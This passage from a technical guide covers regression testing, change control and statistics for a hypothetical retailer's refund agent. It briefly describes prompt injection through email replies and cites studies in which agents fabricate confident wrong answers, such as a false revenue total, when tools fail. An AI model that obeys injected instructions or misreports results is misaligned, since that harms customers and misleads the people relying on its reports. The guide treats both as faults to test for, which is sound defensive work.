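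The third approach is to release small changes quickly, monitor the results and reverse any change that causes trouble. Sculley and colleagues also provide an argument for this approach. They consider component and end-to-end tests insufficient because the outside world keeps changing, and they call for live monitoring with automated responses. Some faults appear only under real traffic, and the cause of a problem is easier to find if only one thing has changed.

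Guo and colleagues followed one Alibaba service through about 80 days of frequent updates. Its error rate declined and, later in the period, stayed below 0.01% on nearly all days. But this rate counts requests that failed because of problems such as lost connections, timeouts and exhausted memory, and would not include a fluent wrong answer. The team also tests extensively before each release, so its record doesn't establish that monitoring can replace testing. And although the retailer can restore old software, it can't easily recover refunds it has already paid.

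For an agent that handles money, impact analysis is probably the best default, as long as every change also gets a small end-to-end test to catch dependencies the analysis missed. Fast release is reasonable when the worst likely effect is minor and reversible. Full retesting is justified when nobody can confidently say what a change might affect, or when the change lets the agent do something new.

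### When evidence about a part carries over

An old component test is still good evidence after a change elsewhere in the system if three conditions hold:

1. The part has an explicit contract, which specifies the inputs it accepts and what it does with them, and it still meets that contract.
2. The contract covers everything about the part that the rest of the system relies on.
3. The inputs that the part receives stay within the range that the tests covered.

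For example, the contract for order lookup might specify an eight-digit order number as input and require the tool to return the items, prices and delivery address within one second. If the retailer rewords the system prompt, the tool's component tests remain valid as long as the agent still sends eight-digit numbers. If the new wording leads the agent to search by customer name, the third condition fails, even though the tool has not changed.

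The second condition is the hardest to check, because people seldom write down everything they rely on. Order lookup may always have listed the newest order first, even though its contract didn't require it. If the model has been treating the first order as the one the customer means, a new sorting rule could make it refund the wrong purchase. Similarly, for inference engines, Guo and colleagues point out that the weights must have the memory layout that a chip's programs require, even when the dimensions of the arrays are unchanged. A contract that specified only the dimensions would not catch a change in layout.

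Their engine, RTP-LLM, suggests how far explicit contracts can contain a change. It separates the code for each model from the shared code that schedules requests and manages memory. To add the model Qwen3.5, the engineers changed 884 lines of model code and only two lines of shared code. The contract did not fully cover DeepSeek-V4, which stores its intermediate results in several forms that the shared code could not yet handle, so adding it took 19,749 lines of model code and 5,207 of shared code. These figures measure only how far each change spread through the code. Even a two-line change to shared code can alter the behaviour of every model that uses those lines.

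### Why natural language makes a poor contract

A schema can require a refund to be a number no greater than 100, but the retailer has to explain in ordinary language which complaints deserve a refund, and its explanation will leave many cases undecided. Customers can write anything, so it is hard to tell whether a new message falls within the tested range.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, studied what happens when a prompt omits a requirement. They collected 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They wrote prompts that each stated only some of the requirements, and checked whether the models' answers met all the requirements.

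When a requirement was left out of the prompt, the models still met it at least 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases. That share was 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as a warning about bad weather. A developer may therefore come to rely on good behavior that the prompt doesn't specify.

Those habits can disappear when the model changes. Across updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3, the models met 5.9% of the requirements omitted from the prompt less often by more than 20%, almost twice the share for stated requirements. When OpenAI moved GPT-4o from its May to its August 2024 version, the model became 14% less likely to mention customer support information unprompted. If the retailer had relied on this habit, its customers would have got less help after the update, even though its records showed no change to the prompt.

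Models followed stated requirements less reliably as prompts grew to include up to 19 of them, with drops of up to 19%, so writing down every requirement doesn't solve the problem. Yang and colleagues improved results by 4.8% on average with methods that used test results for each requirement to improve the prompt. They recommend testing all known requirements, including those the prompt omits.

### Small error rates over many steps

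Component tests can also make a long task look safer than it is. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, errors are independent and nothing recovers from them, then the whole task succeeds with probability:

S = pⁿ

If each step in a 20-step task succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds 82% of the time. If the success rate per step falls to 97%, the task succeeds only 54% of the time. The lamp refund takes five passes through the model, so the same decline would reduce its success rate from 95% to 86%. A tester who tried each step 100 times would expect one failure for each step before the change and three after it, and could easily dismiss the difference as chance.

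The formula is too pessimistic if errors cluster. If the same 3% of conversations cause trouble at every step, the other 97% succeed from start to finish. It is also too pessimistic if the model notices an error and corrects it. If the model recovers from a share r of errors, the formula becomes:

S = (p + (1 − p) × r)ⁿ

Suppose each step works 97% of the time and the model recovers from two thirds of the errors. Counting recoveries, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and a 20-step task succeeds about 82% of the time. A system with 99% reliable steps and no recovery would also succeed about 82% of the time, so an end-to-end score can't distinguish the two.

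The difference matters when the retailer replaces the model. A new model could match the old one's 97% success rate on each step but be unable to recover from errors. Component tests would give the same results for both models, but the success rate on the long task would fall from 82% to 54%.

### How a capable model hides a faulty part

Agents can recover from errors, but how often they do varies greatly. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents completed the task correctly in 18.9% to 67.6% of runs with a faulty tool, depending on the model. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents recovered from malformed tool calls 3.3% to 25.9% of the time. Some agents noticed that their intended change had not happened. Others compared the failed call with the tool's schema and rewrote it.

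Recovery helps the customer, but it hides the fault from a tester who checks only the outcome. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 tasks and made one tool misbehave once in each faulty trial. Kraishan measured recovery by whether the simulated environment (files, bookings and the like) ended in the same state as in a normal run. Two normal runs agreed only 63.3% of the time. Removing a tool lowered agreement to 39.9%, but with timeouts, renamed parameters and corrupted results, agreement stayed within the normal variation. A regression test based on this measure would have missed these three faults.

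This measure can also overstate recovery. The corrupted results in Kraishan's study changed what the agent read but left the underlying data intact, so an agent could finish with the data in the right state even after telling the user a wrong price. The agents treated explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but plausible wrong values in only 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing had gone wrong.

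An agent may succeed without using the tool under test. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe et al., 2026) describes an agent that had tools for converting units but did every conversion from memory. An automated judge gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its use of tools. The conversion tools could have been broken without affecting the first score.

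Iannillo and colleagues collected fault reports from 1,774 public MCP projects and reproduced the same mix of faults in their tests. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23. Most of these faults were permanent, so retrying the call did not help. They tested two models, and the one with 120 billion parameters kept no greater share of its normal score than the one with 20 billion.

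Agents also sometimes give a confident wrong answer when a tool malfunctions. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* reports that this happened in 6% to 26% of the runs with a tool fault. One agent received only half of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

An end-to-end test should therefore examine the steps as well as the outcome. Kohl and colleagues record each action an agent takes and automatically compare the record with the expected behaviour. In the broken lamp case, such a test could check that the first lookup returned the right order and count the retries. If the average number of retries doubles after an update, something is wrong, even if every customer still gets the refund.

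### How Alibaba selects configurations to retest

RTP-LLM supports about 100 models for 6,337 business units at Alibaba. An engineer who changes a shared component to speed up one model could disrupt many others. Guo and colleagues therefore retest the configurations that depend on a changed component. For example, after a change to 8-bit calculations, they would test the models that use 8-bit numbers, on each type of chip that runs them.

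The selected tests include component tests, complete inference requests and speed comparisons. Before a production release, the team runs a broader set to look for interactions that the first selection missed. It then releases the new version to limited traffic and compares its errors, abnormal outputs, delays and resource use with those of the old version. If any of these gets worse, the team pauses the release and may return to the old version.

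The team also compares the lists of cases, hardware and settings before and after it changes the testing system itself, so that a test can't disappear unnoticed. Guo and colleagues don't report how many faults their selection missed or how much testing it avoided, so it is hard to judge how well they chose.

### Predicting which tests will get worse

Alibaba's method depends on engineers knowing which configurations use a component, so it is less helpful for a new prompt or model, which could affect any task. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) proposes running a small sample of tests on the new version and using the results to predict where else it has become worse.

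They tried this on an agent that repairs software, using 500 real problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. CASPER works as follows:

1. It runs the old version on all 500 problems and calculates ten measures of the agent's behaviour, such as the share of steps it spends testing its work.
2. It divides the problems into groups of 5 to 19, so that the agent behaves similarly within each group and either solves or fails nearly all of the problems.
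3. It runs one to four problems from each group on the new version.
4. It uses the changes in failures and behaviour to rank the groups, putting those that have probably become worse at the top.

Muse and colleagues tested two changes of model and two changes of prompt:

| Change | Solved before | Solved after | Groups that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
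| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| New instructions for submitting finished work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| New format for issuing commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

In three of the four cases, the overall score rose while results on some groups of problems got worse. The third change mainly renamed the command for submitting work and clarified when to use it, but the agent solved 29 fewer problems.

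Muse and colleagues evaluated the ranking by measuring how quickly a tester working down the list would find the groups that had got worse. By this measure, CASPER did 7.7% to 49.5% better than a random order. The smallest gain came from running one problem per group after the switch to Kimi, and the largest from running three per group after the new submission instructions. With 52 groups, CASPER needs to run between 52 and 208 problems on the new version before it can rank them.

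Chance variation probably accounts for some of the groups counted as worse. Muse and colleagues counted a group as worse if its failure rate rose at all, so one additional failure could be enough. They also formed the groups from one run of the old version. If the agent solved every problem in a group during that run, the group's score could only stay the same or fall. Rerunning the unchanged agent might therefore have made some groups look worse, but none of the four comparisons included such a rerun.

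CASPER has so far been applied only to software repair, and Muse and colleagues leave changes to tools and inference settings for future work. The retailer could consider CASPER for a new model or system prompt, but would need different measures of behaviour, detailed logs and results from earlier changes to train the ranking.

### Change control step by step

Change control combines these methods into a procedure. For an AI system, it could have seven steps:

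1. **Record the change.** The developer describes it as a difference from the current baseline. Sculley and colleagues recommend that configurations go through full code review and that reviewers can easily see the difference between two versions. The record should also include changes that a provider or tool owner announces, and changes that the retailer discovers itself.
2. **Classify it.** The developer asks whether the change affects what the model reads, how it produces answers, what the agent can do, or only code with an explicit contract. A new permission puts the change in the highest class, however small the edit.
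3. **Analyse its impact.** The developer lists the functions, routes and earlier results that the change could affect, including those that involve the fallback model. If nobody knows whether a result still holds, it goes on the list.
4. **Select the tests.** Every change gets a short end-to-end test, and the affected parts get more thorough tests.
5. **Approve or reject it.** Somebody other than the change's author compares the results with limits that the organisation set before the test.
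6. **Release it.** The first release goes to a small share of traffic, with monitoring that can detect the expected kinds of failure.
7. **Keep a way back.** The old version stays available, and the team tests the return to it.

The second step needs extra care because quality tests can miss new dangers. A model that testers judged harmless when it could only write text may be able to carry out a cyberattack once it has a tool that runs code. Tools that each pass their own tests can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent can leak personal data if one tool lets it read customers' addresses and another lets it send messages to anyone.

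For the fourth step, *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends automatically testing a fixed set of important cases and past failures after any change to the model version, the prompt templates or the way the system retrieves documents, and after major updates to the documents. The tests would allow different wording but check for new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks of private data and greater bias. Because a large test set is expensive to maintain, Zhou would put the most effort into features that could do serious harm.

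The retailer should also check that its tests can detect the faults it cares about, by introducing some deliberately. *AgentAssay* (2026) lists suitable changes, such as removing a tool, reordering the tools, adding misleading information to a description or substituting a weaker model. If the retailer removes order lookup and the agent still scores 96%, the test doesn't measure whether the agent consults the order.

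Returning to an old version can change the meaning of calls that are already waiting, as in the GitHub example, so the retailer should let those calls finish, or cancel them, before it goes back. Sculley and colleagues also recommend limiting a system's actions and triggering an automatic alert when it reaches a limit. A cap on total refunds per hour would contain the damage while the retailer decides whether to reverse a change.

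### Four changes to the refund agent

The retailer could apply the procedure to four changes as follows:

| Change | Earlier results that still hold | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|
| New engine version, same weights | Component tests of all four tools | Prompt format, tool calls, refusals, very long conversations and a sample of complete conversations |
| New fallback model | Component tests of the tools; conversations that the main model handles alone | All 500 past conversations on the fallback, switches in mid-conversation, faulty tools, refusals and spending rules |
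| Reworded refund-tool description | Component tests of all four tools | Complete conversations with both models, especially borderline refunds |
| New email tool | Component tests of the other three tools | Component tests of the new tool, all 500 conversations with both models, data leaks and hidden instructions |

The new engine version gives the agent no new permissions, so the retailer can confine its tests to what an engine can affect. The Kimi K2 case is a reason to check how the engine builds the prompt and extracts tool calls. The tests should also include refusals, which could change if the new version stores intermediate results in fewer bits. The provider has to do some of this testing because the retailer can't see the final sequence of tokens or control how busy the servers are. The retailer should run all 500 conversations if the difference between the sample and the baseline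 is larger than the difference between two runs of the old engine.

A normal end-to-end test would barely exercise the new fallback model. If 2% of conversations reach the fallback, a run of 500 conversations would use it only about ten times. The retailer should therefore send all 500 directly to the new model. It should also interrupt some conversations after the main model has looked up the order or issued the refund, to check that the fallback doesn't refund the customer twice. Deliberately causing tool faults would show whether the new model recovers from errors as well as the old one. The retailer also has to check that the new model still asks for human approval of refunds above €100, unless the refund tool enforces this rule itself.

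Rewording the refund tool's description leaves its code unchanged, and comparing hashes can confirm that its schema is unchanged too. But the model reads the description in every conversation, including those in which it should not pay a refund. A test limited to successful refunds would miss an agent that had started paying refunds it shouldn't. The retailer should include customers who want an exchange, have already received a refund or complain after the deadline, and compare both the number and the amounts of refunds before and after the change. It doesn't need to repeat the tool's component tests unless the new wording leads the model to send arguments that those tests never covered.

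Suppose the old email tool could send only a standard confirmation to the address on a customer's order. The new one can write to any address, attach files and read replies. This change needs a test of the whole system because it gives the agent new permissions and exposes it to text from strangers. A reply could contain a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in text that the agent reads, such as a command to forward another customer's details.

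Zhou recommends putting invented names and record numbers into the test data and trying to make the system reveal them. The retailer could do this with a simulated mail server that records every message without sending it. The agent would fail if it tried to send an invented customer's address to the wrong recipient, even if it answered the original complaint perfectly. If the agent only needs to confirm refunds, the retailer could avoid most of this risk by having the tool's code reject any recipient other than the customer.

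## Regression tests for systems whose outputs vary

A conventional regression test stores the correct output and fails if the new version produces anything else. The refund agent would fail such a test constantly, even if nobody had changed it. It may tell one customer "I've refunded €39 to your card" and another "Your €39 is on its way", and it may search the refund policy before or after it looks up the order. The tester therefore has to decide what all acceptable runs have in common, and then whether a lower score means the agent has got worse or is just due to chance.

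### What to check instead of the exact text

For the broken lamp, the retailer could combine five kinds of check:

| Check | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validity | The refund call has an order number and an amount in the right format | A valid refund for the wrong order |
| Tool calls | The agent looks up the order before it pays | A false statement in the reply |
| Final state | The database contains one new refund of €39 and no other change | A false statement in the reply |
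| Forbidden actions | No refund above €100 without approval, no email to a stranger | Any harm that nobody put on the list |
| Graded answer | A second model judges whether the reply is accurate and polite | Whatever the second model gets wrong |

Ordinary code can perform the first four, so they are inexpensive and repeatable. Checking the final state is often the most useful because it allows any wording and any sensible order of steps. τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, compares the database at the end of each conversation with a target state, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes. But when the agent should refuse a request, such as a refund for a non-refundable ticket, the database should stay unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38%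 of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. For refusals, the retailer should also check that the agent looked up the order and gave the customer the right reason.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the tester didn't foresee. A few rules about order are still worth enforcing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must never delete a file before backing it up. The equivalent for the retailer's agent would be never to pay before looking up the order.

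When the right answer is unknown, a tester can compare the answers to two related requests. For instance, changing the customer's name shouldn't change the refund. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) suggests adapting this technique, called metamorphic testing, to agents.

Any of these checks can be faulty. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. Anthropic found that the marking code had rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. With these problems fixed and a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Someone should read a sample of the failed runs before attributing the failures to the agent.

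### When the grader changes

A model that grades answers has its own version, prompt and serving stack, and its verdicts vary too. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models judge the same answers ten times each at temperature zero, with the version fixed. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a flip rate of 0.13%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 5–10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 4.9%, but it ranked the same models at the top in all ten runs, so most of its noise averaged out. The noise matters more when a release depends on a few borderline conversations. Ayyagari recommends at least five repeats per judge.

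A new version of the grader can cause much more trouble. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) replaced three graders of machine-learning research proposals with their successors. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score while still writing specific comments on each. In a process that selected the top 30%, 59% of the selection would have changed. A newer Qwen model was mainly more lenient, by about a third of a standard deviation.

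If the new grader is uniformly more lenient than the old one, the tester can convert the old scores. If it ranks answers differently, the tester has to use it to regrade the old answers. If it can't tell good answers from bad ones, the tester should not use it. Zhang and Yang propose making about 200 calls on examples of known quality before switching, to find out which case applies.

When a score falls during routine testing, the tester may not know whether the agent or the grader caused it. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, keeps a fixed set of human-graded answers and has the current grader regrade them at regular intervals. The agent cannot affect these stored answers, so a shift in their grades has to come from the grader. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader, the method identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs. With a stricter grading prompt, it did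 so in 110 of 120.

The retailer can avoid most of this confusion by saving the old agent's outputs. When the grader changes, it can then use the new grader to score the outputs of both the old and new agents.

### How much identical runs differ

Even with a perfect grader, an unchanged agent's score varies from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with two harnesses and two temperature settings. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 task attempts. Within each set of ten runs, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the gap.

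In one example at temperature zero, two runs shared their first 93 tokens of reasoning. One then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first agent looked in a single file and later inserted its code in the wrong place. The other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

One of the agents tested solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5), but only 15.5% all five times (pass^5). Pass^5 is the relevant figure for a retailer that wants to treat every customer with the same complaint alike.

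A stable average can also hide unstable tests. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one configuration of a coding agent five times, and the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But of 32 test points, 15 passed every time, one always failed and 16 gave mixed results. The retailer should keep tests with mixed results, which software engineers call flaky and usually repair or delete as defects, and record how often each one passes. For an agent, these are often the borderline cases where a change would show up first.

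*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests running a task 10 to 50 times and requiring a minimum pass rate, such as 80% for a task that should succeed 90% of the time. Ten runs are too few to detect a drop in performance reliably at that threshold. An agent that still succeeds 90% of the time would fail the test by chance in 7% of cases, and one whose success rate had dropped to 80% would pass in 68%.

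*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that getting identical scores from scoring one output repeatedly shows that the scorer is stable, but the agent's outputs may still vary a lot.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose the retailer collects difficult complaints, of which its agent handles 80% correctly, and wants to notice a fall to 77%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none (a two-sided test), and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size, which statisticians call 80% power. If each version gets its own random sample of complaints, the number of tasks per version is:

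n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and d is the difference between them. The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% risk and the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.80, p₂ = 0.77 and d = 0.03, the answer is about 2,900 tasks per version.

If both versions run the same tasks, the retailer needs far fewer:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − d²) / d²

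Here q is the share of tasks on which one version succeeds and the other fails. If q is 10%, about 860 tasks are enough. Tasks that both versions solve or both fail don't affect the difference, so the result depends much less on whether the sample happened to contain easy or hard tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of paired comparison for language models in general.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for faults in inference software, based on a method that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. The test counts the tasks that only the old version solved and those that only the new version solved. If the versions are equally good, each of these disagreements is equally likely to favor either one. If they disagree on 86 of 860 tasks, a fall of three percentage points means about 56 losses and 30 gains,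 a split that equally good versions would rarely produce.

The method was tested on Llama models with up to 25,282 questions. Repeating a run, or changing only the engine or hardware, changed the scores on 1.3% to 2.8% of the questions, and the test correctly flagged none of these runs. With an 8-bit KV cache, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.79 points, which the test detected easily. Two of the test's three variants also flagged a 0.29-point fall in the larger model at the 5% threshold.

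Pairing helps less when the agent is erratic. If the two versions disagree on 30% of the tasks, the retailer needs about 2,600 tasks instead of 860. It can estimate the disagreement in advance by running the old version twice.

A high baseline also makes a drop easier to detect, because scores close to 100% vary less. Detecting a fall from 98% to 95% takes about 590 tasks per version, even without pairing. Anthropic recommends building regression suites from tasks the agent almost always passes. Kübler and colleagues instead suggest removing tasks whose result never changes. Doing so cut a 12,032-question benchmark almost by half and kept 86–89% of the disagreements in two later comparisons. This saves money when an engineer compares many versions of an engine, but the retailer should keep some easy tasks in case an update breaks something its agent has always done correctly.

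### Repeating each task

Running every task several times reduces the noise from the agent, though not the noise from the choice of tasks. For a paired comparison with k runs per task and version, the variance of the average difference is:

variance = (T + R / k) / N

N is the number of tasks, T is how much the true difference between the versions varies from task to task, and R is the variance that a single run of each version adds. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that the noise from individual runs is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so repeating runs is often worthwhile.

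Suppose T is 0.02 and R is 0.08, which together match the 10% disagreement above. Running each task four times reduces the number of tasks needed from about 860 to about 350, but increases the number of runs per version to 1,400. This is worthwhile if the retailer finds it harder to write realistic complaints than to run the agent.

Treating ten runs of each of 100 tasks as 1,000 separate tasks makes the result look more precise than it is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) avoids this error by resampling whole questions, together with all their variants, when it estimates uncertainty. It also compares two samples from the same model, where detecting any difference would reveal a fault in the method. The paper cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40–60% too small.

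Detecting small improvements can require many repeated runs. For SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that each agent needs nine complete runs to detect a two-point difference and 36 to detect a one-point difference, at the typical level of variation they measured. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) made a similar calculation for methods that automatically improve an agent's harness. Across nine papers on such methods, the median reported advantage was 3.4 points. Confirming a gap of that size on the Terminal-Bench benchmark takes 23 independent runs per method, and confirming a 1.2-point gap takes 181.

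### Showing that the new version is not worse

Suppose the retailer runs its 860 tasks on both versions. The old version alone solves about 47 of them and the new one alone about 39, so the success rate has fallen by one point. The 95% confidence interval for the change is:

−0.01 ± 1.96 × √[(0.10 − 0.01²) / 860]

The confidence interval for the difference runs from −3.1 to +1.1 points. It includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. But it also includes a fall of three points, the loss the retailer wanted to rule out, so the result doesn't show that there was no regression. If a team releases every version that isn't significantly worse, almost any version can pass if the test is small enough.

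Non-inferiority testing puts the burden of proof on the new version. As *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains, the tester assumes that the new version is unacceptably worse and looks for enough evidence to reject that assumption. "Unacceptably worse" means worse by more than a margin, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines as the largest difference that does not matter in practice. The tester has to set the margin before seeing the data. The new version passes if the whole 95% interval for the difference between versions lies above minus the margin.

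With a margin of three points, the retailer's new version narrowly fails, because the lower end of the interval, −3.1, is below −3. If the retailer ran 2,000 tasks and again saw a fall of one point, the interval would run from −2.4 to +0.4. The version would then pass even though it is probably a little worse, because the retailer decided beforehand to tolerate a small loss.

A stricter margin requires more test tasks. If the two versions are equally good and disagree on 10% of tasks, an 80% chance of passing requires about 870 tasks for a margin of three percentage points, 2,000 for two and 7,800 for one. The retailer might reasonably accept a two-point margin for the tone of its replies and insist on a one-point margin for correct refunds.

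*AgentAssay* adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail for tests with too few runs. Suppose an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time and does so in 90% of its runs. The agent gets "inconclusive" after 50 or 100 runs and passes only after 200. The paper's rule for comparing two versions is more lenient, because it passes a new version if the drop in success rate is not statistically significant and the test had the planned power. With 2,900 separate tasks per version, an observed drop of one percentage point would pass, even though the confidence interval again extends to a drop of 3.1 points. A non-inferiority test is safer here.

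### Faults that disappear in the average

A fault as rare as Anthropic's misrouting in 2025 barely changes the average success rate, so it is hard to detect by comparing averages. If the fault lowers the success rate of 0.8% of requests by 30 percentage points, the overall rate falls by 0.24 points. By the sample-size formula, with independent samples, the retailer would need about 438,000 requests per version to detect this drop with 80% power.

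About 3,500 of those requests would take the faulty path. If the retailer could send requests straight to that path, the fall would be from 80% to 50% and the same formula gives 36 requests per version, so testing the path directly is far more efficient than adding traffic.

This only works if somebody knows which path to test. When the cause is unknown, the tester can still report separate results for each route, country, tool and type of complaint. In Li's experiments, a monitor that tracked each topic separately detected a mild loss of quality confined to one topic, while one that pooled all topics never raised an alarm, even when the stronger grader marked 30% of the answers. Muse and colleagues cite a similar recommendation, to fail a new version if its performance drops on any one group of related tasks. But each additional group adds another chance of a false alarm.

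### Many tests and repeated looks

If an unchanged agent takes twenty independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A team that investigates every alarm would waste a lot of time and probably start to ignore them.

The Holm–Bonferroni correction keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed. The tester sorts the twenty p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 5%/20, or 0.25%, the next with 5%/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. When *evalci* (2026) applied a correction for multiple comparisons to a public ranking of several models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant.

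The stricter thresholds also make real faults easier to miss, so it helps to consider beforehand how many benchmarks a fault would affect. Kübler and colleagues found in simulations that pooling all the benchmarks works best if a fault affects most of them, while testing the largest single drop works best if it affects only one. For the retailer, pooling would suit a new inference engine, and testing the largest drop would suit a reworded tool description.

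Repeating a failed test until it passes can hide a regression. If a degraded agent has a 30% chance of passing each time, it has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

Checking the results after every run increases the chance of a false alarm, just as running many tests does. Li applied an ordinary significance test after each new result to data in which nothing had changed, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of cases. A tester who wants to check results before all the runs are finished needs a sequential test, which accounts for repeated checks.

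Stopping early can save a lot of money. *AgentAssay* estimates that a check of 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 if a complex run costs $5 to $15. It recommends the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose the retailer wants to know whether its agent still succeeds 90% of the time or has dropped to 80%:

1. The tester starts with a score of zero.
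2. Each successful run lowers the score by 0.118, the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.8.
3. Each failed run raises it by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 0.2/0.1.
4. The agent passes if the score reaches −2.25 and fails if it reaches 2.89. In between, the tester continues.

Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and five failures in a row are enough to fail. These limits give roughly a 5% risk of rejecting a good agent and a 10% risk of accepting one that has dropped to 80%. The paper's formulas give an average of about 54 runs for either agent, compared with about 100 for a test of fixed length. Its worked example lists only 34 for the degraded agent, which doesn't match its formula. An agent whose true rate is between 80% and 90% may need more runs.

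Li uses a different sequential method that works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bases each bet only on earlier results. If the claim is true, the chance that the money ever grows to 20 units is at most 5%, however often the tester checks the results. The tester therefore doesn't have to decide in advance when to stop.

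### What a clean record can rule out

A margin of two or three points makes little sense for forbidden actions, such as sending one customer's address to another. The retailer hopes to see none at all. If n independent runs contain no such action, the highest rate p still compatible with this result at 95% confidence follows from:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the calculation behind Zhao's 119 conversations without a serious failure. After 500 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be 0.6%, or 600 failures in 100,000 conversations. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that safety-critical tasks succeed on every run, but even after 50 clean runs, the true failure rate could be almost 6%.

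The bound also applies only to conversations like the tested ones. Testing the agent on 500 polite complaints provides little evidence about how it handles customers who try to trick it. Repeating one complaint 500 times has the same problem, since the results provide little evidence about how the agent handles any other complaint.

The retailer would need about 30,000 test runs with no unapproved refund above €100 to show by testing alone that fewer than one conversation in 10,000 leads to one. It would do better to have the refund tool's code reject such refunds, and a few component tests can check that it does.

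## Replay, staged release and monitoring after release

The retailer chose its test conversations itself, so they may not resemble what customers send next month. Real traffic can help fill that gap, and there are several ways to use it:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Recorded sessions, with one part changed | How the changed part behaves in a past situation | The new version takes a path that the recording doesn't cover |
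| Shadow running | Copies of live requests | What the new version would have done | Tools with side effects, and customers' later messages |
| Staged release | A share of live traffic | Real results for both versions | Rare or slow faults, which reach real customers |
| Continuous evaluation | Fixed tests and a sample of live sessions | Changes over time | Sessions that nobody may inspect |

### Replaying a recorded failure

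An agent's failure is hard to reproduce because the model may answer differently the next time and the data behind its tools may have changed. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records a run at its boundaries, the points where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses a route. At each boundary, the tool stores the input, the output and details such as the model version.

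In a full replay, every boundary returns its recorded output, so the run repeats exactly without calling a model. In a cut-point replay, the developer picks some boundaries to run live with new code, and the others return what they returned before. In one of the paper's examples, a request to sell about $1,000 of a stock became an order for 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The regression test for it works like this:

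1. The first model call returns its recorded output, the faulty order for 1,000 shares.
2. The order tool runs live, with a new limit on the value of an order.
3. The last model call also runs live.
4. The test passes if the tool refused the order.

If every step returned its recorded output, the order tool would never run and the test could not tell whether the repair worked.

The benchmark contains six such failures. In the other five, an agent took the size of a refund from the order number, sent money in the wrong currency, emailed too many people, paid a substituted account or deleted a production file. All six tests failed on the original code and passed on the repaired code and a harmless edit. Chawla and Koul then introduced 192 small faults into the repaired tools, such as a changed comparison sign. The tests caught 51. Another 110 made no difference to the outcome on the recorded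 input, and 31 changed only details that the tests were designed to ignore. None of the faults the tests missed let the recorded harmful action through, but each recording covers only one input. If a later edit raised the order limit to $100,000, the test would still pass, because $190,000 is still over the limit.

These results show that the mechanism works, but not how many real failures it would catch. Chawla and Koul wrote the failures, repairs and tests together, and the runs had only three steps and used scripted stand-ins instead of models.

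### When a recording no longer fits

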